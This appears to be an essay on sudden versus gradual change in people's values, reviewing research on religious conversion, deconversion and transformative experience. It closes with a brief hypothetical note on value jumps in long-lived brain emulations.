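# Sudden value change: conversion, radicalization and transformative experience, and the risk over long lives

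## Sudden and gradual change in what a person values

A person's values, the things they consider important and live by, can change suddenly or over many years. The best-known sudden case is Saul's. In the Book of Acts, Saul is a Pharisee who persecutes the first Christians. On the road to Damascus he sees a blinding light and hears the voice of Jesus, and within days he is preaching the faith he had wanted to destroy. As the Apostle Paul, he became one of its greatest leaders. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, a philosophical paper, treats his case as a paradigm of conversion. Acts is a religious narrative written some decades after the events, so it is weak evidence of how fast the historical Saul changed. But it clearly shows the pattern of a settled life, a brief upheaval, and then another settled life with opposed aims.

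A long relationship can change a person as much as a sudden transformation can, but gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that no single early step, such as smiling at a new acquaintance, having coffee with them or going on to dinner, transforms anyone. Yet after decades with a partner, a person may find that their preferences, projects and way of seeing the world have all changed in ways they could not have imagined at the start.

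A *value jump* is a large change in what a person values that happens quickly compared with the stable periods before and after it. *Gradual drift* is change in values that builds up from many small steps. The difference matters most for predicting what a person will care about later. Ten years of slow drift give some idea of how someone's values will change over the next ten, but ten years without a jump are a much weaker guide to whether one will happen the following year.

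### Values, beliefs, tastes and traits

According to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023), most social scientists think of values as deep-rooted, abstract motivations that guide or explain a person's attitudes, opinions and actions. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, traces this view back through several theories. One of these, Milton Rokeach's 1973 theory, defines a value as an enduring belief that one way of acting, or one state of existence, is preferable to its opposite. Rokeach listed 36 values, half of them ends such as self-respect and half of them means such as courage, and proposed that everybody holds all 36 and differs only in how they rank them. On this account, even the most drastic change in a person's values is a reordering, because nobody gains or loses a value.

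Schwartz kept the ranking but allowed ties. He also proposed that values have a fixed structure, the same for everyone, in which some values are compatible and others conflict. For example, security and tradition are compatible because both call for order and self-restraint, while tradition conflicts with hedonism. If he is right, a large rise in one value should usually come with a fall in the values that conflict with it, so a value jump should change much of the ranking.

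Rokeach and Schwartz both class values as a kind of belief, which can lead people to confuse them with ordinary beliefs about how things are. If a donor learns that her charity wastes its money and gives to another instead, her belief has changed, but she cares about relieving poverty as much as before. A taste is a liking for a particular thing, and a man can come to like olives without changing his values. Values are more general. They apply across situations, and Schwartz points out in *Understanding values* that this separates them from attitudes and norms.

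A personality trait is a tendency to feel and behave in a certain way, and it can change separately from a person's values. A sociable woman may grow quiet in old age and still value friendship above everything else, and a shy man may take up a political cause and stay shy. In everyday judgement, people do not separate personality from values. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) cites experiments by Molouki and colleagues in which people's judgements of whether an experience was transformative depended on how far it departed from a person's self-concept, above all in morality or personality. Someone who says "she became a different person" may therefore mean that her temperament changed, her values changed, or both.

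It is unclear whether Saul's values changed at Damascus. One could argue that he wanted to serve God both before and after, and had only learned something about what that required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the reading on which only his beliefs changed, because the conversion altered the whole way he lived. This reply is not decisive, because a new belief can transform a person's conduct without changing their values, as the donor's case shows on a small scale. We would need to know how Saul ranked his ends before and after his conversion, and we cannot learn that from Acts, though researchers who study living converts can at least ask them about their own.

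### Opting, converting and drifting

In *Opting* (1985) and *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished three ways in which people come to a turning point in their lives. She compared decision theory, the mathematical theory of how to choose given one's beliefs and preferences, to Newtonian mechanics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. She argued that decision theory likewise works only for middle-sized decisions. The smallest decisions leave nothing to weigh. For example, a shopper in front of identical boxes of corn flakes simply takes one (Oxford University Press, 2021). The largest decisions are those that change the person who makes them.

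She called making such a decision knowingly *opting*, and gave it four features. First, it affects the person's core, by which she meant their beliefs and utilities, or how they take the world to be and how much they value the things in it. Second, it is irrevocable, because going back would be impossible or ruinous. Third, the person is aware of all this and believes they have a genuine choice between viable alternatives. Fourth, the rejected option keeps a "shadow presence", and the person may go on using it to judge how their life has turned out. Her examples include King Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved, and the biblical Ruth, who followed her mother-in-law to a foreign country.

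A decision can be irrevocable conceptually as well as practically. An emigrant who regrets leaving can sometimes move back. But if emigrating changed what she cares about, she cannot return as the person who left, and Ullmann-Margalit doubted whether "going back on the decision" then means anything.

Someone who is *converting* also knows that a great change is coming, but does not experience it as a choice and typically feels compelled. Afterwards, converts condemn their former life as wrong or wicked rather than wondering about the alternative they did not take. Ullmann-Margalit counted St Paul as a convert, and suspected that Tolstoy was one too when he went to live among Russian peasants. Changing religious affiliation is not enough to count as converting. The composer Gustav Mahler and the poet Heinrich Heine moved from Judaism to Christianity to remove an obstacle to their careers,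 and on her account such a change can be an ordinary decision.

In *drifting*, the reverse case, a person knows that they are making decisions but does not notice that any of them is big. It becomes clear only in retrospect that the decisions together set the course of their life. The decades-long relationship, with its coffees and dinners, fits this description. Ullmann-Margalit took her evidence from the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who reported in 1977 that people often slide into careers and marriages through a series of small commitments. They also cited a study that found the same of lawbreakers, who may never decide at any single stage to live by crime.

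Her scheme sorts cases by how the person sees the situation, and she admitted that opting and converting might look much alike to an onlooker. The label therefore depends on the person's own testimony, which can mislead. She speculated that people who find an open choice unbearable may arrange their thoughts until one option looks inevitable, so that a decision comes to feel like a conversion. The scheme also does not measure pace. "Drifting" means failing to notice the stakes, whereas gradual drift, as defined above, refers to the rate of change. The two often occur together, but a person can be fully aware that their values are gradually drifting.

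She also set aside turning points that come from outside, such as an accident, a death in the family or conscription. That is too narrow for studying value change, since such events may alter a person as deeply as any decision. *Transformative Choices* (Chang, 2015) takes a wider view. A person may change through an event, whether or not they chose it, as when military training turns a cadet into a killer. The act of choosing may also change a person. Chang's example is the painter Gauguin, who became committed to his art at his family's expense by choosing to leave them for Tahiti.

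Philosophers also disagree about whether reasons play any part. Ullmann-Margalit thought that causes and psychological motives usually drive conversion, while people expect reasons to govern opting. She argued that reasons are inadequate even for opting, because the person must use present values to judge an outcome that they will later assess with different ones. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, agrees that people often make their biggest decisions with little reasoning but denies that they have to. Her example is a teenager who sees her mother secretly eating on a religious fast day. What she sees is not an argument against the faith, but it can start a train of thought that ends in a reasoned decision to leave. This seems to describe many cases better, and it implies that a change with a sudden trigger may still be reasoned.

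### Size, speed and approval

Changes in what a person values can differ independently in size, in speed, and in whether the person approves of them afterwards.

Size is the hardest of these to pin down. Sunstein (2023), in *Deciding to Opt*, describes the core of a person as their conception of their identity and of what they care about most, and gives as examples of core-changing decisions becoming a monk, changing nationality, having a child and getting divorced. Ullmann-Margalit offered something closer to a scale, with three levels:

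- At the bottom, a person revises particular probabilities and utilities. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed how such a revision can spread in an orderly way: given the old degrees of belief, and the new ones for the few propositions that an experience touched directly, one can calculate all the rest. The structure of the old scheme survives.
- In the middle lies the way in which the person assigns values and weighs evidence to begin with. Here too many assignments move at once for anyone to deduce the new scheme from the old. She compared it to a gestalt switch, the flip by which the same drawing suddenly looks like a different object.
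- At the top are the rules of rationality themselves, which she associated with Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions.

She placed big decisions at the middle level. If she was right, a model that works by small, local updates could handle the bottom level well and still fail on the changes that matter most. But she postulated this kind of change without measuring it. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics also records the view that transformation comes in degrees along a continuum. On that view, any line between a large change and a moderate one is partly a convention.

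Speed is easier to define but easy to misjudge in practice. Two surveys of the same person, taken ten years apart, may give the same results whether the person changed suddenly in the third year or gradually over the decade. People can also slow a change on purpose. Ullmann-Margalit described a strategy of dividing a big decision into smaller, reversible ones. For example, a couple live together before they marry, or a professor teaches abroad for a term, and then for a year, before accepting a permanent post there. By then, the final step may hardly feel like a decision. This strategy avoids a sudden change and gives the person a chance to turn back, but the total change may be just as large.

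A *self-endorsed change* is one the person approves of by the values they hold after it. In a note to *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they were parents. He had a child, became boring as he had foreseen, and was happy. His earlier self did not want the preferences that his later self was glad to have, and Ullmann-Margalit leaves open which self should judge the change.

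### Conversion, radicalization and transformative experience

*Conversion* is taking on a religious or comparable commitment that reorganizes a person's goals and identity. Ullmann-Margalit noted that it need not be religious, citing conversions to and from communism. *Deconversion* is giving up such a commitment.

*Radicalization* is movement towards extreme opinions or extreme action for a cause. The two need separate treatment because a person can hold an extreme view for life without acting on it, or join in violence out of loyalty to friends while caring little about the doctrine.

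In 2014, the philosopher L. A. Paul defined a *transformative experience* as one that both teaches a person something they could not have learned otherwise and changes their core preferences. Her standard example is having a first child. Tasting an unfamiliar food may teach a person something new in this way, but it doesn't change their core preferences.

Conversion, radicalization and transformative experience may each involve a value jump, but all three can also happen gradually. A convert may have moved towards the new faith for years, a radical may have arrived by steps too small to notice, and love can transform a person without any one decisive day. Researchers studying value jumps can ask people who have been through any of the three.

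### Very long lives

Human lives last for decades, so records of how a person's values changed cover decades at most. Some writers have considered minds that might last far longer. A *brain emulation* would be a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. *Human imitation* is a broader term for any computer system, learned or emulated from a brain, that is meant to think and act as a given person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so these longer lives are hypothetical.

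Calendar time is a poor measure of such a mind's age. *Subjective time* is measured by how much thinking a mind has done, and on a computer it may pass faster than clock time. An emulation running at a hundred times the speed of a living brain would go through a thousand subjective years in ten calendar years. Its owner might start it with a trusted person's values and consult it a decade later, after it had done more thinking than any human ever has.

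A mind that lives for centuries would have many more occasions for a value jump than a human being has, and even a small yearly chance can add up over that time. But the yearly chance might fall as the mind's commitments settle, or the mind might live in surroundings with few of the pressures that convert or radicalize people. Much depends on what sets off these changes in ordinary lives and how often they happen. Past drift might not reveal the risk, because an observer who measured the mind's drift during calm centuries and projected that rate forward could keep forecasting values close to the original ones until the year of the jump.

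## How religious conversion happens

Psychologists who studied conversion around 1900 took Saul's case as their model and looked for causes inside the individual. From the early 1960s, sociologists studied how people meet a religious group and come to share its outlook, and described mostly gradual change. Stout and Dein (2013), in *Religious conversion and self transformation*, trace this shift and the new view of converts as people who actively search for meaning. The difference matters for predicting value jumps, because an observer might see a conversion coming if it develops over years but would have no warning of one that happens without preparation.

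### William James and the divided self

The American psychologist William James, in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), defined conversion as the gradual or sudden process by which a divided and unhappy self becomes unified and happy through a firmer hold on religion. His classic example of division, in the lecture *The Divided Self, and the Process of Its Unification*, is Saint Augustine, who wanted a chaste religious life but kept putting it off. Augustine wrote that he had two wills, an old one that long indulgence had strengthened and a new one still too weak to overcome it. The struggle ended when he heard a voice in a garden telling him to read, opened the Bible at random and found a verse against sensual living. He had admired chastity long before that day, but only then did the new will begin to govern his life.

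James pictured the mind as groups of ideas, each gathered around an aim. He called the group from which a person habitually acts the "habitual centre of his personal energy". This centre moves all the time. A president on a camping holiday drops his official cares and habits, then resumes them when he goes home. If he never went home, he would in practice be a different man. For James, a person is converted when religious aims move from the edge of the mind to its centre and stay there.

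He admitted that psychology could not say exactly why the centre moves in a given case, and used an analogy instead. Experience can weaken a system of ideas as alterations weaken a building, while habit keeps it standing. A new perception or an emotional shock then brings it down, and the ideas settle into a more stable arrangement. The shock can be small because the system was already due to collapse. Mathematical models of sudden switching, which a later section covers, describe a similar pattern.

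The French philosopher Théodore Jouffroy's loss of faith fits the image well. He dated it to one December night, which he spent pacing his room as his beliefs gave way one after another, but that night he was recognizing a change that had happened slowly. He wrote that his mind had been sliding away from Christianity little by little, so quietly that he would have been horrified to hear anyone say so.

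The same lecture on the divided self describes a sudden change that had nothing to do with religion. A young man squandered his inheritance in two or three years, lost his friends, and went out intending to kill himself. He stopped on a hill overlooking the estates he had once owned, sat there for hours, and resolved to get them back. He started that day by shovelling coal for a few pence, and died a miser worth £60,000. The story comes from an essay by John Foster, who did not claim to know every stage of the man's life, so it works better as an illustration of sudden value change than as evidence for it.

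James also used the psychologist Edwin Starbuck's distinction between two types of conversion. Some converts build up new habits by effort, usually gradually. Others struggle until they give up, and the change then seems to come by itself, much as a forgotten name comes back once we stop trying to remember it. This second type would explain the feeling of compulsion that Ullmann-Margalit considered typical of conversion. James did not think the two types differed radically, since even people who work at their conversion often find that the last step comes only when they stop trying.

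The most abrupt case in William James's second lecture on *Conversion* is Alphonse Ratisbonne, an irreligious French Jew who became a Catholic in Rome in 1842. An acquaintance had persuaded him, half as a joke, to wear a religious medal and accept a copy of a short prayer. While waiting for this man in a small church, Ratisbonne had a vision of the Virgin Mary and came out a believer. He gave up his plans to marry, became a priest and founded a mission in Jerusalem. He seems to have had little preparation, though he recalled that the words of the prayer had run through his head for days and that he had dreamt of a black cross the night before.

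James explained sudden conversions by mental activity outside awareness. Hypnotists had shown that people may carry out an instruction after waking without remembering that they were given it, and invent a reason for what they did. He proposed that in some people religious ideas similarly develop unnoticed, then break into consciousness with a force that seems to come from outside. On this view, sudden and gradual converts differ in temperament, but the change itself could be much the same.

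George Coe's study of 77 people who had converted or tried to gave this some support. Those who reported a striking transformation were more likely to have had odd impulses, hallucinations on the edge of sleep and religious dreams, and most responded passively to hypnosis. But Coe counted a change as striking if it seemed to the convert to be unlike gradual growth, so suggestible people may have experienced, or described, an ordinary change more dramatically.

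The idea of hidden preparation is also very hard to disprove. If a convert remembers earlier doubts or dreams, they count as signs of it, and if he remembers nothing, the preparation may have been entirely hidden. James's lectures give good reason to think that some people change very fast, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because of how he chose his cases. He thought that most revival converts were imitating a pattern, and deliberately looked for adults with more original experiences.

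### The ages of Starbuck's converts

Starbuck collected written accounts from 192 converts, and the ages at which 1,265 people converted. Few converted before 10. Conversions rose steeply to a peak at about 16, then fell quickly, and were rare after 30. Many of his respondents were young, so he might have missed later conversions, but older respondents showed the same pattern. Of 122 women who were over 40 when they answered, 105 had converted by 23. Almost all his respondents were Protestants, most of them American, and more than half of the ages came from the alumni records of a single Methodist seminary.

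These figures do not give the chance per year that someone will convert. Starbuck counted only converts, and calculating that chance also requires knowing how many people of each age had not yet converted. Late conversions may be rare because people settle as they grow older, or because those most open to conversion have already converted. James thought that some people might never be capable of conversion, but he warned against assuming this group is fixed, because people who have been cold to religion for decades sometimes warm to it late in life. If the decline comes only from the most susceptible people converting first, it is little evidence of whether any one person's chance falls with age.

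Starbuck also compared young evangelical converts with adolescents in general. Both groups went through brooding, doubt and a sense of their own imperfection, then came out more confident. Among the converts this period was about a fifth as long and much more intense. He concluded that the churches shortened an ordinary process of growing up by bringing it to a crisis. James added that in denominations that did not expect a crisis, young people would make essentially the same change without one. If they were right, a person's surroundings partly determine how quickly the change happens.

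Early figures on how long conversions last came from a hundred evangelical church members. According to James, 93 per cent of the women and 77 per cent of the men admitted to some backsliding, but for most of them this meant only that their enthusiasm rose and fell. Just six reported a change of faith. These figures probably overstate how stable conversions are, because everyone in the sample was a church member, so it would have missed most of the people who converted and later left.

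### Lofland and Stark's sequence

Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, gave other people a much larger part in the process. The two sociologists worked from the life histories of early members of the Unification Church, a new religious movement of Korean origin, on the American West Coast. They arrived at seven conditions, which Greil and Rudy, in *What Have We Learned from Process Models*, quote in full. To convert, a person must:

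1. feel a lasting and acute tension;
2. be used to solving problems in religious terms;
3. come, as a result, to see themselves as a religious seeker;
4. meet the group at a turning point in their life;
5. form an emotional bond with at least one member, or have one already;
6. have no strong attachments outside the group, or none that still pull against it;
7. have intensive contact with members, if they are to become an active worker for the group.

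The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society describes the first three conditions as predispositions, which a person brings along, and the other four as situational. The conditions are cumulative, so each one reduces the number of people who might still convert. Many people live under strain, for instance, but someone who takes it to a doctor or a trade union does not meet the second condition, and a seeker with a close and sceptical family does not meet the sixth.

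James thought the decisive events in conversion happen within one mind. *Becoming Believers* (Smith and Stewart, 2011) summarizes Lofland and Stark's view of conversion as a weakening of ties in one social network and a strengthening of ties in another. Someone whose friends nearly all belong to the group will hear its beliefs every day and seldom hear an objection. The two accounts are compatible, since new friendships could help weaken an old system of ideas, but an observer would look for different warning signs under each.

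Life histories of members cannot show how many people go through the same recruitment and decline to join, which requires counting everyone exposed to it. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the British sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who had attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Roughly nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did left within two years. Fewer than one in twenty therefore became lasting members, although all of them had been interested enough to attend. Intensive contact with believers is far from sufficient for conversion. Joining for a few months may not count as a value jump, because no stable period follows it.

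### Which steps have held up

Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, called the sequence the most refined and widely cited model of conversion in sociology, and checked it against an American Buddhist movement, Nichiren Shoshu. They questioned most of the conditions, including the tension that is supposed to start the process. They found the most support for emotional bonds with members and intensive contact. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998), in *Spiritual Conversion*, judged that models of this type had had "limited success" in predicting who would convert.

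Lofland later maintained that the model was only an example of how one might model conversion to a particular movement, according to an encyclopedia entry by Edward Breschel. In 1981, he and Norman Skonovd described six types of conversion: intellectual, mystical, experimental, affectional, revivalist and coercive. Personal bonds are central to the affectional type, but a person who converts through solitary reading may not need a bond with any member.

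The evidence for bonds also has a weakness, because much of it concerns joining a group rather than changing values. Snow and Machalek (1983) objected to counting every member of a group as a convert, because people belong in different ways and with different degrees of commitment. A 1972 study of new Mormons by Seggar and Kunz defined conversion as a change of membership and concluded that it is gradual and leaves core beliefs alone. Zinnbauer and Pargament replied that this shows only that joining a church need not be a radical change. Friendship probably explains who joins better than it explains whose values change. The same problem arises in studies of recruitment to violent groups.

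### Rambo's stages

Lewis Rambo's 1993 model keeps the idea of stages but is much less strict about their order. It starts from the *context* in which a person lives, including family and politics. A *crisis* then unsettles the person, who goes on a *quest* for something better and has an *encounter* with an advocate of the new faith. During *interaction*, the person takes part in rituals, forms new relationships, learns the group's way of talking and takes on a role in it. The last two stages are *commitment*, usually a public declaration, and the *consequences* for how the person lives.

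Rambo allowed the stages to repeat or come in a different order, which makes the model more realistic but also hard to refute. He offered it as a guide to analysis rather than a universal law. Some of his predictions are easier to test. He expected conversion to be more common among people at the margins of a society, who have less to lose, and among people whose old beliefs and values are close to the new ones. If the second prediction is right, conversions that overturn a person's values should be uncommon.

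*Becoming Believers* draws on eighteen months of weekly meetings of a new spiritualist group, whose members tried to contact the dead. One researcher joined the group to study conversion as it happened. Smith and Stewart concluded that most of the process takes place before a person formally meets an advocate. The five other members already had interests that inclined them toward spiritualism when they joined. One, brought up as a Baptist, already felt that "there must be something else", and another was drawn to Eastern ideas of invisible forces in the body.

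The meetings also showed that people can act as believers before they believe. When the researcher "channelled" a spirit and then insisted there had been none, the group's leader told him he had remarkable talent. At the end of the session, another member admitted that her own spirit had not been real either, and asked whether he thought any of it was. One small group is too little evidence for a general rule, especially since the researcher took part. But a study based on attendance would have counted her as a committed member, and one based on later testimony might have missed her doubt.

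### How many conversions are sudden?

Shortly before his death, John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, wrote that he had found 652 members of his society in London who were very clear about their religious experience. Every one of them said that deliverance from sin had come in an instant. Wesley said that if even one in twenty had described a gradual change, he would have believed them. Because none had, he concluded that the change is commonly, if not always, instantaneous.

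Eleven born-again Christians in a London congregation of the Church of England gave Stout and Dein quite different accounts. A few could name an exact moment, but most described slowly deciding to commit themselves to beliefs they had held passively for years. Their church did not teach directly about conversion or present public accounts of dramatic conversions, whereas the Methodists treated a crisis as necessary for salvation. Eleven people are too few for an estimate, and the two groups lived more than two centuries apart, but the difference suggests that what a church teaches affects what its converts report.

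In the eighteenth century, the New England theologian Jonathan Edwards described how this happens, in a passage that James quotes. Edwards wrote that a convert's experience is often a "confused chaos" at first. The convert then picks out the parts that resemble the steps the church expects, and thinks and talks about them until they stand out and the other parts fade. Ministers encourage this because they want a clear account. The final story can therefore be wrong about the order and speed of events even if nobody lies.

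Conversion also gives people a reason to revise their past. According to Stout and Dein, Snow and Phillips found that converts tend to search their past for evidence of discontent or crisis, and that their new movement encourages this. McKinnon argues that everyone rebuilds their life story more or less continuously, and that religious conversion is an acute case. This casts doubt on findings such as the psychologist Chana Ullman's, from 1989, that 80 per cent of converts reported serious distress in the two years before they converted. The distress may have been real, but people who did not convert might find as much in their own past if they had a reason to look.

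Converts' retelling affects some parts of Lofland and Stark's sequence more than others. Researchers usually learn about tension and turning points from what converts remember, but they can watch friendships and intensive contact develop. Personal bonds may therefore have better support partly because they are easier to observe.

A convert may accurately remember a sudden moment that was the last step of a long process. One woman whom Stout and Dein interviewed dated her decision to become a Christian to about February 2002, but described it as the culmination of several months, "if not a year or two", of searching. She would count as a sudden convert if a questionnaire asked whether there had been a definite moment, but as a gradual one if it asked how long the change had taken. All the informants who reported a precise moment had been searching beforehand.

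Rambo observed that converts are likely to see their transformation as faster and more profound than their mentors do. The mentors are not neutral either, but the disagreement suggests that converts overstate how quickly they changed. Zinnbauer and Pargament sorted 130 Christian students into spiritual converts, people who had gradually become more religious, and people whose religion had not changed. The first two groups both differed significantly from the third, but the study did not strongly distinguish them from each other.

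Stout and Dein think dramatic conversions are probably the least common kind, though they remain the stereotype because they are vivid. Their judgement is reasonable, but nobody can get a reliable percentage from stories that converts told afterwards. To get one, researchers would have to question people both before and after they converted, as panel studies do, and often enough to distinguish a change that took a week from one that took a year.

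## What conversion changes, measured before and after

Until the end of the twentieth century, most researchers questioned converts only after they had converted. In *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed this work along with research on personality change in general. They concluded that the effect of conversion depends on the level of personality. Conversion seems to have very little effect on basic traits, such as how sociable or anxious a person is, but it can profoundly change a person's goals, feelings, attitudes, behaviour, identity and sense of what life means. They found this pattern in both sudden and gradual conversions, and among converts to Western, Eastern and new religions.

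If they are right, a person's values can change suddenly with almost no change in their scores on a personality questionnaire.

The review also warned that most of its evidence was retrospective, relying on what converts remembered, or cross-sectional, comparing converts with other people at a single time. Cross-sectional studies cannot show whether the two groups already differed before the conversions. In 2011, for example, Halama and Lačná asked converts and their close acquaintances to recall what the converts had been like before. The answers showed improvements in four of the "Big Five" personality traits: emotional stability, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Prospective studies, which question people before anyone knows who will convert, have not found such a broad improvement.

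### Ten values, three years apart

Hui, Cheung and colleagues, in *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, measured values directly, which few prospective studies of converts have done. They recruited Chinese participants through churches, universities and Facebook advertisements in Hong Kong and Macau, and surveyed them online six times over three years. Of 455 people who were not Christians at the start, 46 called themselves Christians at the end. All but two of these converts had no religion before. The researchers compared them with 92 people who had been Christians throughout and 92 who had never been, both groups chosen to resemble the converts in age, sex, education and income. The average age was about 24.

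Personality, values and general beliefs about society did not predict who would convert. Neither did having close friends who took part in religious activities, even though personal bonds were the best supported of Lofland and Stark's conditions for conversion. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the question was about friends at the start of the study, and the bonds that matter may form later. The belief that only one religion could be true did predict conversion. People who held it had about nineteen times the odds of converting that others had, though 46 converts are too few for a precise estimate.

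Over the three years, the converts' traits changed no differently from those of the other two groups. Their values did, on five of the ten that Schwartz's questionnaire measures. The number after each is its effect size:

- Tradition rose among the converts, towards the level of the people who were Christians throughout the study (0.057).
- Achievement fell in general, but most steeply among the converts (0.040).
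- Benevolence, or concern for the people one is close to, rose among the converts and fell in both other groups (0.038).
- Conformity fell among the converts, which took them further from the Christians (0.035).
- Power became more important to the non-Christians, while the converts hardly changed (0.035).

These effect sizes are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in scores, after setting other effects aside, that comes from the groups changing differently over time. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large, so these effects were small to medium. The study's largest difference was in stress (0.069), which fell mainly among the converts.

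The test statistic that Hui and colleagues reported implies that converts' benevolence scores rose by an average of about 0.43 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much the changes varied from convert to convert. If those changes followed a bell curve, about two in three converts scored higher than before, and one in three scored lower.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain all five results, since ten tests at the usual threshold would produce only about one false positive in every two such studies. The tradition result is still hard to interpret, because participants' answers to the questions on that scale agreed poorly with each other. The scale's reliability coefficient was 0.35, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7. Such noise more often hides a real change than creates a false one, but it leaves unclear what changed.

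Schwartz's theory predicts some of the pattern. It opposes concern for others to personal success, so benevolence should rise as achievement falls. But it also places tradition and conformity close together, and among the converts tradition rose while conformity fell. Hui and colleagues speculate that becoming a Christian in a very secular society takes some willingness to defy expectations, and that conformity might recover as converts spend time with other Christians. This is plausible, but they did not follow the converts for long enough to find out. They also state in their discussion that converts gave up power and acquired conformity, which their results do not support.

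### Traits in New Zealand and the Netherlands

Two larger studies looked mainly at personality. *Religion and the Development of Character* (Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues, 2020) used nine years of data from a New Zealand panel, whose members answer the same survey repeatedly. According to a summary on the religion website Patheos, the study had 31,604 participants and found no personality change before conversion. Afterwards, converts scored higher on conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood) and honesty-humility (which includes modesty and a lack of greed).

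Honesty-humility is the trait closest to a value, since someone who becomes less greedy presumably cares less about wealth. Patheos interprets the results as partial support for the old idea that conversion transforms personality. But with a panel this large, researchers can detect an average change far too small for a convert's friends to notice, so the direction of these changes is little evidence of how much anyone was transformed.

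Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, followed a representative sample of about 20,000 Dutch adults through eleven waves of questionnaires, during which 181 of them converted to Christianity. At the time of conversion they became slightly less emotionally stable, less extraverted and less agreeable, none of which the researchers had expected. Their well-being did not change. Bleidorn and colleagues concluded that psychological changes around conversion are generally small and appear mostly in religious belief and practice.

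Lower emotional stability is the same as higher neuroticism, so the two panels agree on this point. The result fits poorly with James's view that conversion made unhappy people happier. Patheos suggests that converts in a largely secular country may feel isolated. That does not explain why converts in Hong Kong, which Hui and colleagues also describe as highly secular, became less anxious and less stressed. The results may differ because the Hong Kong converts were mostly young, while the Dutch panel covered adults of all ages.

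The Dutch converts went to services and prayed more often as their conversion approached, but their belief in God did not increase. They may have acted as believers before they believed, as members of the spiritualist group did in Smith and Stewart's study. Or many may have believed in God for years before they joined a church. In that case, any change in belief came well before the recorded conversion, and a researcher looking for a jump in values around that date would miss it.

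### Leaving a religion

The same Dutch panel contained 450 deconverts, about two and a half times the number of converts. Their religious belief and practice declined before, during and after leaving. They also became less agreeable, less conscientious and less open to new experience when they left. In the New Zealand panel, according to Patheos, personality began to change before people left, with honesty-humility rising and agreeableness also falling. Both panels suggest that leaving is part of a longer process.

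Chen and Streib (2026), in *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*, covered a much longer period. They drew on two decades of research with 4,451 participants in Germany and the United States, 502 of whom they could follow over time. They compared people who said they had left the religion they grew up in with people who had stayed, using measurements from about eight years before and eight years after. Those who left had scored lower on every dimension of religiosity at the start, and still did afterwards. The strongest predictors of leaving were weak belief in the truth of their religion's texts and teachings, and a low rating of their own religiousness. High openness, low extraversion and poor relations with other people also predicted leaving. Afterwards, deconverts enjoyed effortful thinking more and were again less extraverted.

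On this evidence, the typical deconvert was not a devout believer who suddenly lost faith, but the timing is uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and Streib counted the eight years from when people reported their deconversion. Some may have left their childhood religion long before that, even before they filled in the first questionnaire. If so, their low scores resulted from leaving and could not have predicted it.

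It is also unclear which traits make someone likely to leave a religion. *Predicting deconversion. Concurrent and cross-time correlations in three samples* (2024) gives a longer list of predictors, including low agreeableness, a weak sense of purpose and low self-acceptance.

Values seem to matter more for leaving a religion than for joining one. *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?* (Jarrett, 2018) describes how Hui's team also followed more than 600 Chinese Protestants for three years. During that time, 188 of them stopped calling themselves Protestants, and most of these became non-believers. At the start, the leavers already valued conformity, tradition and benevolence less than the others did, and self-direction, pleasure and power more. They later differed from the others in how their beliefs changed, such as coming to believe more strongly in fate, but not in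 how their traits changed. For many of them, leaving may have brought their religion into line with values they already held.

*Personality and values of deconverts* (Saroglou, Karim and Day, 2020) compared 404 Belgian adults in a single survey. According to Patheos, the deconverts' values resembled those of people who had never believed, though the deconverts cared somewhat more about the transcendent. This fits the Hong Kong result, but one survey cannot show whether the deconverts' values changed before they left religion, afterwards, or at all.

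### Commitments at a summer camp

All these studies leave months or years between questionnaires. *Longitudinal Study of Religious and Spiritual Transformation in Adolescents Attending Young Life* (Schnitker, Barrett and Emmons, 2014) took measurements closer to the event. It surveyed Western European teenagers up to two weeks before a Young Life summer camp, on the journey home, and again about a year later. Young Life is an evangelistic Christian organization that invites campers to commit or recommit their lives to Jesus at the end of their stay.

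Of the 134 who answered on the way home, 42 said they had recommitted their lives to God, and only two said they had committed for the first time. That questionnaire was mainly about these decisions. The researchers did not measure character and well-being until the following year, so the study shows to within days when people made their commitments, but not how fast anything else changed.

Only 45 teenagers completed all three questionnaires. Ten of them had recommitted at camp, and none had made a first commitment. Recommitting was barely correlated (0.10) with change in religious commitment over the year. Of the 45, nine became more committed by at least half a standard deviation, and eleven became less committed by at least that much. A year later, 22 per cent were not sure whether they had recommitted at camp.

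The measure closest to values combined patience, gratitude and responsibility. Recommitting at camp did not predict higher scores on this measure. Scores did rise among teenagers who became more religious over the year, but the statistics supported the reverse direction equally well, so becoming more considerate may have made them more religious. Those who recommitted had better well-being a year later than their earlier scores predicted, though this finding is based on ten people.

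Feelings just after a conversion may also be a poor guide to lasting change. Schnitker and colleagues cite a 1981 study in which Paloutzian compared people at different times after converting. People who had converted within the past week reported a very strong sense of purpose, those at one month were no different from non-converts, and those at six months were moderately high. Each group was made up of different people, so the dip at one month may not be real. Still, a researcher who surveyed converts only in the first week could mistake excitement for a lasting change.

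### Speed, averages and labels

Yearly surveys cannot distinguish a change that took a weekend from one that took eleven months, and a smooth average curve does not show that individuals changed gradually. Suppose four people each start going to church overnight, one three years before formally joining, one two years before, one a year before, and one on the day of joining. The share attending would climb steadily from a quarter to all of them. The rise in attendance among the Dutch converts could therefore consist of many abrupt changes.

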